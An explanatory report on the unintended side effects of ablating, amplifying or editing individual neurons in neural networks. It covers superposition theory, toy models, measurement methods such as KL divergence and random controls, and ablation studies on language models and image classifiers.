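# Collateral Damage from Ablating or Editing Individual Neurons

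## Neurons, features and how side effects are measured

A neural network computes with many small units called neurons. Researchers switch a neuron off to learn what it does, rewrite weights to correct a fact, or delete a group of neurons to remove an unwanted skill. Collateral damage is any unintended change in behaviour caused by these interventions. For example, a language model edited to change one fact may start to get other facts wrong.

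In theory, such damage should occur when a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, because some neurons must then help represent several properties, and changing one should disturb them all. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do represent more properties than they have neurons, and remarked that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Researchers dispute how far the argument applies to those models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of neurons can account for some behaviours, and that this set is about as small as the one needed when using the units researchers had devised to replace neurons.

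### What a neuron reads and writes

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a running vector, the residual stream, for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each token's vector separately. The neurons discussed here are in the MLP blocks.

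A neuron works in three steps. It takes the dot product of the normalised residual-stream vector x with its own weight vector w, which measures how far x points in the direction of w. It then passes the result through a nonlinearity σ, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation, a single number a. Finally the layer multiplies a second, fixed vector v by that activation and adds the product to the residual stream. For a layer of n neurons:

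MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b, where aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here b and the cᵢ are constants learned in training. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls vᵢ an "output vector". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) gives the example of a model with ten layers of 3,000 neurons each, where each token puts a weight on 30,000 output vectors and only a few of the weights are high.

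Neuron i's output vector vᵢ is the same for every input, and only its multiplier aᵢ varies. Switching off the neuron therefore subtracts exactly aᵢvᵢ from the residual stream at that layer. Any further change in behaviour comes from how later layers respond to the missing vector.

Most recent models use a gated version of this design, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe in detail. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, a gate g and a linear input u, and its activation is

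a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron responds, and the linear input sets the size and sign of the response. The same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, so a label based only on its positive activations may miss what it does when its activation is negative. Llama, Qwen and OLMo models use this form, and Gemma models use a close variant.

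In this report, "neuron" means a coordinate of the MLP's activations after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection, the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. Arora and colleagues use the same definition. Some papers apply the word to coordinates of the MLP block's output or of the residual stream, but those coordinates have no special standing. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could apply a linear transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The nonlinearity inside the MLP rules this out for neurons because it acts on each coordinate separately. The models of two to four billion parameters examined in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) each have about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

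### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) settle for an interpretable property that most people would recognise, which excludes any concept a network might have but people lack. The condition that the network *uses* the property is also demanding, because an observer can often decode a property from the activations even though it plays no part in the output.

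The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction in activation space. If the layer's activations form the vector h, then

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j on this input and dⱼ is its feature direction. A direction that lies along one neuron's axis gives the feature a neuron of its own. Any other direction spreads the feature over several neurons, perhaps thousands. To read feature 1 back, one can take the dot product of h with d₁. For directions of length one this returns f₁ plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with d₁, and that unwanted contribution is interference.

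A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found one in a model with 70 million parameters that fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. The term doesn't specify a cause, but one proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition with two conditions. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. The second condition excludes networks whose features overlap but cannot be recovered this way.

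When a layer of neurons holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But neurons can also respond to several features when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In an example from Shi and colleagues, with invented labels, a layer has two neurons and two features, French and Python code. If French has the direction (1, 0) and Python has (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, French becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Python becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, and anyone inspecting them one at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet there is no superposition, because the two features fit in two dimensions. Their directions are still perpendicular, so the dot product with the French direction returns the strength of French without any contribution from Python.

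Zeroing one neuron in the rotated layer would still disturb both features, but a researcher could instead remove the French direction and leave Python intact. This wouldn't work if the two directions overlapped, because removing one would also remove part of the other.

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions in advance, so researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes feature strengths f = ReLU(W(h − p) + q), most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation vector h as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by f. An experiment on an SAE feature tests only an estimate of the network's own feature, because the rebuilt vector never matches h perfectly and, as Shi and colleagues note, an SAE may split one feature of the network into several dictionary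 entries.

### Ways of intervening

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation while the model runs. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) lists the usual replacement values. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on some other input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.3 on ordinary text and 2 on French text. Mean ablation sets it to 0.3 or a little higher, depending on how much French the dataset contains, while zero ablation sets it to 0, below its normal value even on ordinary text. The replacement value can therefore do harm of its own. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates this harm from the effect of losing the information the neuron carried.

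Researchers amplify a neuron by multiplying its activation or fixing it at a high value. This tests whether the neuron can cause a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

Both leave the weights unchanged, so the model returns to normal once the researcher stops, whereas a weight edit is permanent. Pruning a neuron means setting its output vector to zero, which is equivalent to zero ablation on every future input. Subtler edits change the output vector without zeroing it. ROME (rank-one model editing), one of the best-known methods for changing a stored fact, adds a multiple of one shared vector to each output vector in an MLP layer, so it edits many neurons at once.

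The last family acts on a direction. Subtraction removes a fixed amount of a feature direction d from the activations h, giving h − αd, where α sets the amount. Projection removes whatever amount is present, giving h − (h · d)d when d has length one. Some concepts need several directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares three ways of choosing them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier for the concept, projects out the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats. Mean projection uses the difference between the average activation of one class and the average of all the others. LEACE is proven to remove all linear information about the concept.

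### Measuring the target and the bystanders

Assessing an intervention's collateral damage requires measuring both how much the target behaviour changed and how much it changed all the behaviour that should have stayed the same. An intervention is specific when it changes the target behaviour a lot and the other behaviour little. The editing literature also calls this locality. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the unintended change as the distance between the model's behaviour before and after the edit on a query unrelated to it. This definition doesn't specify which queries or distance measure to use, and those choices can change whether an edit is judged specific.

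Perplexity on unrelated text is the easiest measure of side effects to compute. It measures how badly the model predicts each next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Because perplexity is averaged over all the text, it may change little even if the model loses a skill that the text rarely requires. Measuring different kinds of text separately helps to detect such damage. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron that responded to French, they compared the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on French with the loss in other contexts.

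General benchmarks, such as multiple-choice science exams, show whether the model is still usable. They can miss a large drop in the probability of the right answer, because the score doesn't change as long as that answer still ranks first.

Other tests check whether an edit has changed neighbouring facts. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The test then asks for the mother tongue of Montesquieu and counts a success if "French" remains more probable than "English". This score can miss side effects because it ignores every word except those two and depends on the prompt. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. Placing the edited statement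 in front of each test question cut the score of the language model GPT-J, edited with ROME, from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so part of the drop came from the harder prompts.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole vocabulary. If P(w) is the probability of next token w before the intervention and P\*(w) the probability after it, then

KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P\*(w)]

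with the sum over every token w. The result is zero when nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues show how much more it can register. They made 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model several times over, each time weakening the penalty that protects other knowledge. Between the strongest and the weakest setting, accuracy on neighbouring facts slipped from 89.7 to 87.1 per cent, which looks harmless. KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552, and the share of test prompts on which the edited model kept its original top choice of next token fell from 95.4 to 74.1 per cent. KL has the reverse weakness: it also counts harmless changes of wording, and a value of 0.5 means little without something to compare it with.

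### Why a random control is needed

Removing any part of a network lowers performance somewhat, so the standard practice is to compare the damage from removing a chosen set of neurons with the damage from removing a random set of the same size. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced such a baseline for directions, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied it to two methods of removing information about grammatical dependencies from BERT, an older language model. INLP removed 779 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 8.7 per cent. Removing 779 random directions cut it even further, to 4.7 per cent, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT relies on grammatical information. Mean projection removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent, against 94.0 for its random control, which is evidence that BERT does use this information.

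Control neurons should match the chosen neurons in number, come from the same layers and have activations of similar size, because a random neuron that is almost always inactive makes any chosen neuron look important by comparison.

Bystander tests are still needed when there is a random control. In the following invented example, a researcher has identified 20 "French neurons" and measures next-token accuracy, in per cent, on four kinds of text.

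| Text | Intact model | 20 "French neurons" off | 20 matched random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 36 | 56 |
| German | 59 | 36 | 56 |
| English | 63 | 41 | 60 |
| Python code | 62 | 38 | 58 |

Accuracy on French falls by 24 points, six times the drop under the random control. The other three rows fall by 23, 22 and 24 points, an average of 23, so the effect on French is only one point larger than the average effect on the rest. The 20 neurons matter a great deal but are not particular to French, which a paper reporting only the first row would not show. They may do something that all text prediction requires, which would explain why a search for neurons important to French finds them.

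Li and Subramani found this pattern in real models. For each of six tasks, they switched off the components that an attribution method identified as important for the task, and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set of the same size and type. They then computed a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task lost when its own components were switched off minus the average it lost when the other tasks' components were. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 points under one attribution method and 5.4 under another, although on most tasks these sets did clearly more harm than random ones. For individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 and 26.8 points. The exception was the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, where switching off the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged.

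## What superposition predicts when one neuron is changed

A few lines of algebra show how much each feature loses when a researcher switches off a neuron it shares with other features, and why many of these losses may be too small to notice.

### Deriving the loss

Take a layer of n neurons whose activation vector h is, as before, a sum of m feature directions of length one, weighted by the feature strengths: f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Write aⱼ for neuron j's activation and dᵢⱼ for its entry in the direction of feature i. Then

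readout of feature i = dᵢ · h = dᵢ₁a₁ + dᵢ₂a₂ + … + dᵢₙaₙ

Each neuron supplies one term of this sum, so zeroing neuron j removes dᵢⱼaⱼ. But aⱼ depends on every active feature, because aⱼ = f₁d₁ⱼ + f₂d₂ⱼ + …. Substituting this in gives

loss in the readout of feature i = dᵢⱼ²fᵢ + dᵢⱼ × (sum of fₖdₖⱼ over all other features k)

The term dᵢⱼ²fᵢ is the feature's own loss. The squared entries of a direction add up to one, so dᵢⱼ² is the share of feature i that neuron j carries. The remaining terms are cross terms, which arise because zeroing neuron j also removes the interference it passed on from other features. Cross terms can have either sign, so zeroing a neuron may make one readout more accurate and cause a false positive in another.

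Each feature's shares across the neurons add up to one, so in a layer with m features and n neurons, the own losses from zeroing a neuron total m/n on average. If the layer has ten times as many features as neurons, zeroing an average neuron removes ten features' worth of readout. That could mean losing ten features entirely or 1 per cent of each of 1,000 features, depending on how the network has arranged its directions.

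In a transformer, later layers read from the residual stream, not directly from the neurons, so the dot product of the later layer's reading vector with neuron j's output vector replaces the first dᵢⱼ. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and it also covers amplification, because doubling a neuron's activation adds exactly what zeroing it would remove.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on artificial inputs x in which each feature was zero with some probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each model compressed these features into fewer hidden units, h = Wx, and then reconstructed them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two hidden units, when the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept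 all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Representing more features than dimensions reduced the model's error only when the output had a ReLU, because the ReLU can cut off small or negative interference.

Suppose that the pentagon has one corner on the axis of the first hidden unit. Squaring the entries gives each feature's own loss.

| Feature | Direction | Lost when unit 1 is zeroed | Lost when unit 2 is zeroed |
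|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 10% | 90% |

Each column adds up to 250 per cent, or m/n = 2.5 features. Unit 1 looks dedicated to feature 1, but zeroing it also removes most of features 3 and 4. Zeroing unit 2 damages four features.

Changes in the cross terms add to the damage. Suppose only feature 3 is active, with strength 1. In the intact network, its readout is 1 and feature 2's is 0.31. Zeroing unit 1 lowers feature 3's readout to 0.35 and raises feature 2's to 0.56, so the inactive feature now has the higher readout.

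These figures don't apply to MLP neurons, because the hidden layer in this toy model is linear, so its axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Rotating the pentagon by a quarter turn would swap the two columns of the table without changing the network's behaviour.

Elhage and colleagues then built versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which fixes the axes. In the more informative version, the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. This needs the hidden ReLU, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and it takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons. When features were active often, each neuron served one feature. When features were rarely active, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. Neurons for the most important features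 tended to remain dedicated to them. Many others had one main feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small ones. Zeroing such a neuron should hurt its main feature badly and the rest slightly, and a researcher who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations wouldn't know which other features to check.

Some of the trained networks also contained neurons that cancelled interference. In one example, a neuron reads feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It sends the correct value, 1, to the first output, but it also sends a false value of 4 to the second, which a different neuron suppresses. Zeroing the suppressing neuron would therefore produce a strong output for feature 2 when that feature is absent, an effect one couldn't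 predict from a list of what each neuron represents.

The networks were tiny and their data artificial, and the paper itself calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Larger layers

Suppose first that a layer has 1,000 neurons instead of two, and that every feature has a random direction involving all of them. Each neuron then carries on average a thousandth of each feature, so switching off one neuron has almost no effect on any feature. To noticeably damage a chosen feature, a researcher has to zero many neurons. The 124 neurons that carry the most of it, about 12 per cent of the layer, hold half of the feature. Zeroing them also removes about 12 per cent of every other feature, because they carry only a proportional share of those. Removing 90 per cent of the chosen feature would take 444 neurons and would also remove about 44 per cent of every other feature.

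Projecting out a feature's direction removes the whole feature and damages other features much less than ablating neurons does. Each other feature loses a fraction equal to the square of the dot product between its direction and the one removed. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this fraction averages 0.1 per cent.

Suppose instead that the layer holds 10,000 features and that each uses only ten neurons, chosen at random and with equal weights. There are 100,000 connections between features and neurons, so each neuron serves about 100 features and carries a tenth of each. Zeroing all ten neurons of one feature eliminates that feature. About 960 other features use at least one of the ten, and most of these lose a tenth of their readout. The remaining 9,000 or so keep their full readout.

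| Directions | Intervention | Target feature loses | Other features lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Zero its strongest neuron | 1% | 0.1% each |
| Dense | Zero its strongest 124 neurons | 50% | 12% each |
| Dense | Project out its direction | 100% | 0.1% each on average |
| Ten neurons each | Zero one of its neurons | 10% | 10% for about 100 of them |
| Ten neurons each | Zero all ten | 100% | Usually 10%, for about 960 of them |
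| Ten neurons each | Project out its direction | 100% | Usually 1%, for about 960 of them |

With dense directions, superposition implies that switching off one neuron hardly matters and that switching off a large set damages everything. It therefore doesn't imply that switching off one neuron will visibly damage many abilities. For both layers, it predicts that switching off neurons to remove a feature damages neighbouring features more than removing the feature's own direction does. "Removing one concept: neurons compared with feature directions" covers the measurements.

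### Why removing a direction also has side effects

The 0.1 per cent figure depends on the directions being random, but training can favour placing particular features close together or opposite each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that theoretical work has mostly studied rare, uncorrelated features, which avoids this complication.

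If the directions for French and Spanish had a dot product of 0.5, projecting out French would remove a quarter of Spanish. In an antipodal pair, two features point in exactly opposite directions, so projecting out either one removes the other completely. Elhage and colleagues found that their larger toy networks tended to use this arrangement over a wide range of settings. The networks also tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions when there was room and to place them close together when there wasn't, so in a crowded layer the features most damaged by removing another could be closely related concepts.

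The damage also grows with the number of directions removed. Projecting out 100 random directions from a space of 1,000 dimensions removes about 10 per cent of every remaining feature.

Subtracting exactly f₁d₁ would remove feature 1 and leave every other feature's own contribution intact, but this requires knowing the feature's strength f₁ on each input. The dot product h · d₁ gives f₁ plus interference from other features. In the pentagon, feature 2 alone produces a dot product of 0.31 with d₁, so projecting out d₁ removes part of feature 2's contribution even when feature 1 is absent. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues warned that researchers can't simply remove a direction in superposition, even one known to be a feature direction.

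### From a weaker readout to changed behaviour

A weaker readout changes what the model does only under certain conditions. The most basic is that the neuron would otherwise have been active, because zeroing a neuron whose activation is already zero has no effect. Suppose each feature in the layer with ten neurons per feature appears on one token in 100,000. A neuron that serves 100 features is then active on about one token in 1,000, usually because of just one of them. Zeroing it therefore usually damages one feature at a time, and the damage to all 100 appears only over a very large body of text.

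If removing a neuron that is active on 1 in 1,000 tokens raised the model's loss by 0.1 on each of those tokens, the average loss over all text would rise by only 0.0001. A perplexity of 20 would become 20.002, so a hundred small harms could easily go unnoticed. Other ways of changing a neuron are not limited to those tokens. Fixing its activation at a high value, for example, adds its output vector on every token, including those where it would have been inactive.

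Later layers may also filter out the error. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two polysemantic neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron for cars can have a threshold high enough that it responds only when A and B are both active. A dog nose activates only B, which is not enough to reach the threshold, so the interference goes no further.

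The same threshold can magnify a loss. Suppose neurons A and B each contribute 1 in response to a car wheel, and the car neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5). Switching off A halves the sum but lowers the car neuron's activation from 0.5 to 0, so the car feature disappears completely. If ten neurons each contributed 1 and the threshold were 5, switching off any one of them would only lower the activation from 5 to 4. Two networks with the same amount of sharing can therefore differ greatly in how fragile they are.

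### Computing with shared neurons

The examples above assume that the layer only has to hold its features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that a layer can also produce more new features than it has neurons, even though computing each one from old features requires the nonlinearity. The paper's main task is to compute the AND of every pair in a set of yes-or-no features, for example whether a text is both French and about cooking. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 only when both inputs are 1.

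Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives every neuron the same threshold, so that a neuron activates whenever at least two inputs in its subset are active. To find the AND of a pair of inputs, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs can also activate some of those neurons, but averaging over many neurons keeps the error small.

Suppose this design has 200 inputs and 5,000 neurons, and each input connects to each neuron with a probability of one in ten. There are 19,900 pairs of inputs, about four times the number of neurons. Each pair shares about 50 neurons, and each neuron is shared by about 200 pairs. Zeroing one neuron therefore removes about a fiftieth of the readout for each of about 200 ANDs. The effect is very similar to that in the layer where each feature used ten neurons.

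Such sharing could arise without special design. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs readable, so an untrained network already contains them. A model may never use most of these ANDs, so counting the features that a linear readout can detect in a neuron can overstate the expected collateral damage.

Errors are a bigger problem in deep networks, because each layer works from the slightly wrong outputs of the one before, so the error can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues solve this by inserting a cleaning layer after every computing layer, which pushes each readout back towards 0 or 1. These cleaning layers would also repair most of the damage from removing a single neuron, for example by pushing a readout that had fallen from 1 to 0.98 back up. Superposition therefore predicts some tolerance to losing a neuron,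 even though neurons are shared.

A real model, the early language model GPT-2, shows hints of such tolerance. Researchers who shifted its activations found plateaus in which small changes hardly affected the output, and Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. However, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* describes the model as much less sensitive to shifts in plain random directions than to shifts in random directions matched to the statistics of its real activations. Tests with plain noise may therefore overstate how well a model copes with a missing neuron.

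Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to find an upper limit on how many features can share a layer in this way. A network that can compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs needs different parameters for different lists, which takes at least about m′ log m′ bits. A weight matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² entries, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, this is roughly 7.5 million features, or 750 per neuron, up to a constant factor. Storing features is far easier than computing them, and the number that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

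Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their limit and make no errors, as long as only a few features are active at once. In these networks, inputs that each affect few outputs pass through small, overlapping groups of neurons assigned to particular outputs. Adler and others later found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

A limit of 750 features per neuron would allow a lot of collateral damage, but trained language models may be nowhere near that limit. Results from small trained networks can also be misleading. One toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to a flaw in the training targets, which mixed the inputs together. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

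### The case against superposition in MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that trained transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She restricts the claim to well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere. Her reasons are that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, that compression is needed much more in the residual stream, that error correction is probably not worthwhile, and that a method for decomposing networks has found fewer active MLP components than neurons.

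The noise argument can be tested on the constructions meant to show that computing in superposition works. In the invented network with 200 inputs, a pair with only one active input should read 0. If one other input is also active, the pair reads about 0.1, because a tenth of its neurons are connected to that input. The false reading rises to about 0.5 with six active inputs in total and to 1.0 with eleven, which matches the reading when both of the pair's inputs are active and no others are. A wider network would reduce this error, but superposition is meant to reduce the number of neurons needed.

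In the general result of Hänni and colleagues, a deep network that imitates a circuit with m features in each layer, at most s of them active at a time, needs a width of about m^(2/3) × s², leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 neurons and three active features, that allows about 37,000 features, nearly four per neuron. With ten active features it allows only 1,000, far fewer than the 10,000 possible if each feature had its own neuron. The break-even point is between four and five active features, and including the logarithms would lower it further. The exact construction of Adler and Shavit also scales poorly with the number of active features. Allowing v active features multiplies the required network size by about v × 2ᵛ × log m, and for ten features the first two factors alone exceed 10,000.

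This supports Linsefors when many features are active at once, as may well be the case on ordinary text. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are rare enough for their model. But the calculation rules out only these designs. A trained network doesn't have to compute every AND or keep every error small, and it can put features that never occur together on the same neuron without interference. The noise argument is therefore strong against neurons that each serve hundreds of frequently active features, but weak against neurons with one main function and a few rare ones, like those in the absolute-value networks.

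Her point about error correction fits the same results, since the design with cleaning layers needs twice as many layers as the circuit it imitates. A transformer that followed this design would use half of its MLP layers to correct errors. GPT-2's plateaus suggest that some correction takes place, though perhaps in a form that needs fewer layers.

The component count comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), who include Linsefors. Their method divides a network's weight matrices into simple parts and tests which parts matter on which inputs. Without superposition, one would expect to find fewer active parts than neurons. But the count depends on the method, which could merge several rarely used mechanisms into one part or miss them.

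Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, but that doesn't require a neuron to do unrelated jobs. A neuron that promotes French place names could help with thousands of facts about France, each of which also depends on other neurons. Switching it off would damage many related facts, and a researcher could guess which ones from the neuron's meaning. Early audits give some support to this account. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

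If Linsefors is right, an MLP layer has no more features than neurons, so the average neuron carries at most one feature's worth of readout. A feature could still be spread over several neurons, as in the rotated layer described earlier, so switching off one neuron could affect two features. But the total damage would be far smaller than in the examples with 10,000 features.

### Interference in the residual stream

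Even a neuron with only one function writes its output vector into a residual stream that it shares with everything else. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured how much this crowding matters in a trained one-layer transformer. Its residual stream had only 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the MLP's output. They then calculated virtual weights, which measure how strongly one token, position or feature influences another or pushes the model towards a particular next token. The model had 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights.

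Some of these weights made no sense. When the model reads the piece "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the direct connection from that piece most strongly promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions, so adjusting one connection shifts others. The connection runs from an input token to the output without passing through any neuron, so it is evidence of superposition in the residual stream regardless of what the MLP neurons do.

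To see how much such connections matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions and, for samples of the weights, whether removing a weight raised or lowered the loss. The push towards "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed it. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection the strongest helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

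If this pattern held for a neuron's output vector, most of its accidental overlaps with other features would do nothing, and losing some of them would improve the model. The noticeable damage would come through the comparatively few connections the model relies on. However, the study didn't switch off neurons, and its interventions can't be copied in the original model. A virtual weight is a product of several weight matrices, so editing the model's parameters can't remove one without changing others.

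## Switching off single neurons and measuring everything else

Much of the early work on switching off single units used image classifiers. A unit in these networks is usually a convolutional filter, which detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Switching it off sets its output to zero at every position.

### Small averages and large local losses

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer one for the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. For each unit they took the average activation on the class that activates it most, μ₁, and the average on all other classes, μ₂, and computed

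selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A selectivity score of 1 means that the unit responds to a single class, and 0 means that it responds equally to all. In the digit network, selectivity hardly predicted how much the loss rose when a unit was switched off (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less than the others, mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how networks work.

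Average accuracy over all classes can barely change even when accuracy on a few classes falls sharply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class counts for 1/365 of the average, so these two losses together lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

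The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Yet switching off any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units matter to most classes, some only to particular classes and some to none.

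Selectivity seemed irrelevant because overall accuracy averages the damage across classes. If switching off a unit reduces accuracy on one class by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points, so the unit looks one-seventh as important as one whose removal reduces accuracy on every class by 1 point. When Zhou and colleagues ranked units by their worst effect on any one class, the more selective units did more harm.

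Switching off a unit can hurt recognition of several classes even if the unit carries only one feature. Bedrooms and youth hostels both contain beds, so losing a unit that only detects beds would hurt recognition of both. In a network trained on ImageNet, switching off a unit that responded to trade signs on white backgrounds hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three often carry lettering, so this damage alone doesn't show that the unit is polysemantic.

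Accuracy rose slightly for a few classes after an ablation, and these classes had no obvious connection to the ablated unit. Interference could explain the gains, since removing a neuron also removes the errors it passes on. They could also be due to chance, because the ImageNet test set had only 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points.

The visual concepts a unit responds to partly predict which class will be harmed most by ablating it. Zhou and colleagues scored how well each unit's activations matched about 1,200 visual concepts and trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from those scores. The classifier picked the right class out of 365 for 39 per cent of units from networks it had not seen in training.

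In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by ablating them one at a time, then removed the top units together. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent (chance is 50). Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent.

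The side effects were larger than Bau and colleagues suggest when they describe the overall accuracy as "hardly affected". If every class has the same number of test images, a drop of 0.7 points in overall accuracy across 365 classes means that the losses in individual classes add up to about 256 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so more than half of the damage fell on other scenes. Those scenes lost between 0.4 and 0.7 points each on average, and some may have lost much more. This is unsurprising, because many of them also contain snow or trees.

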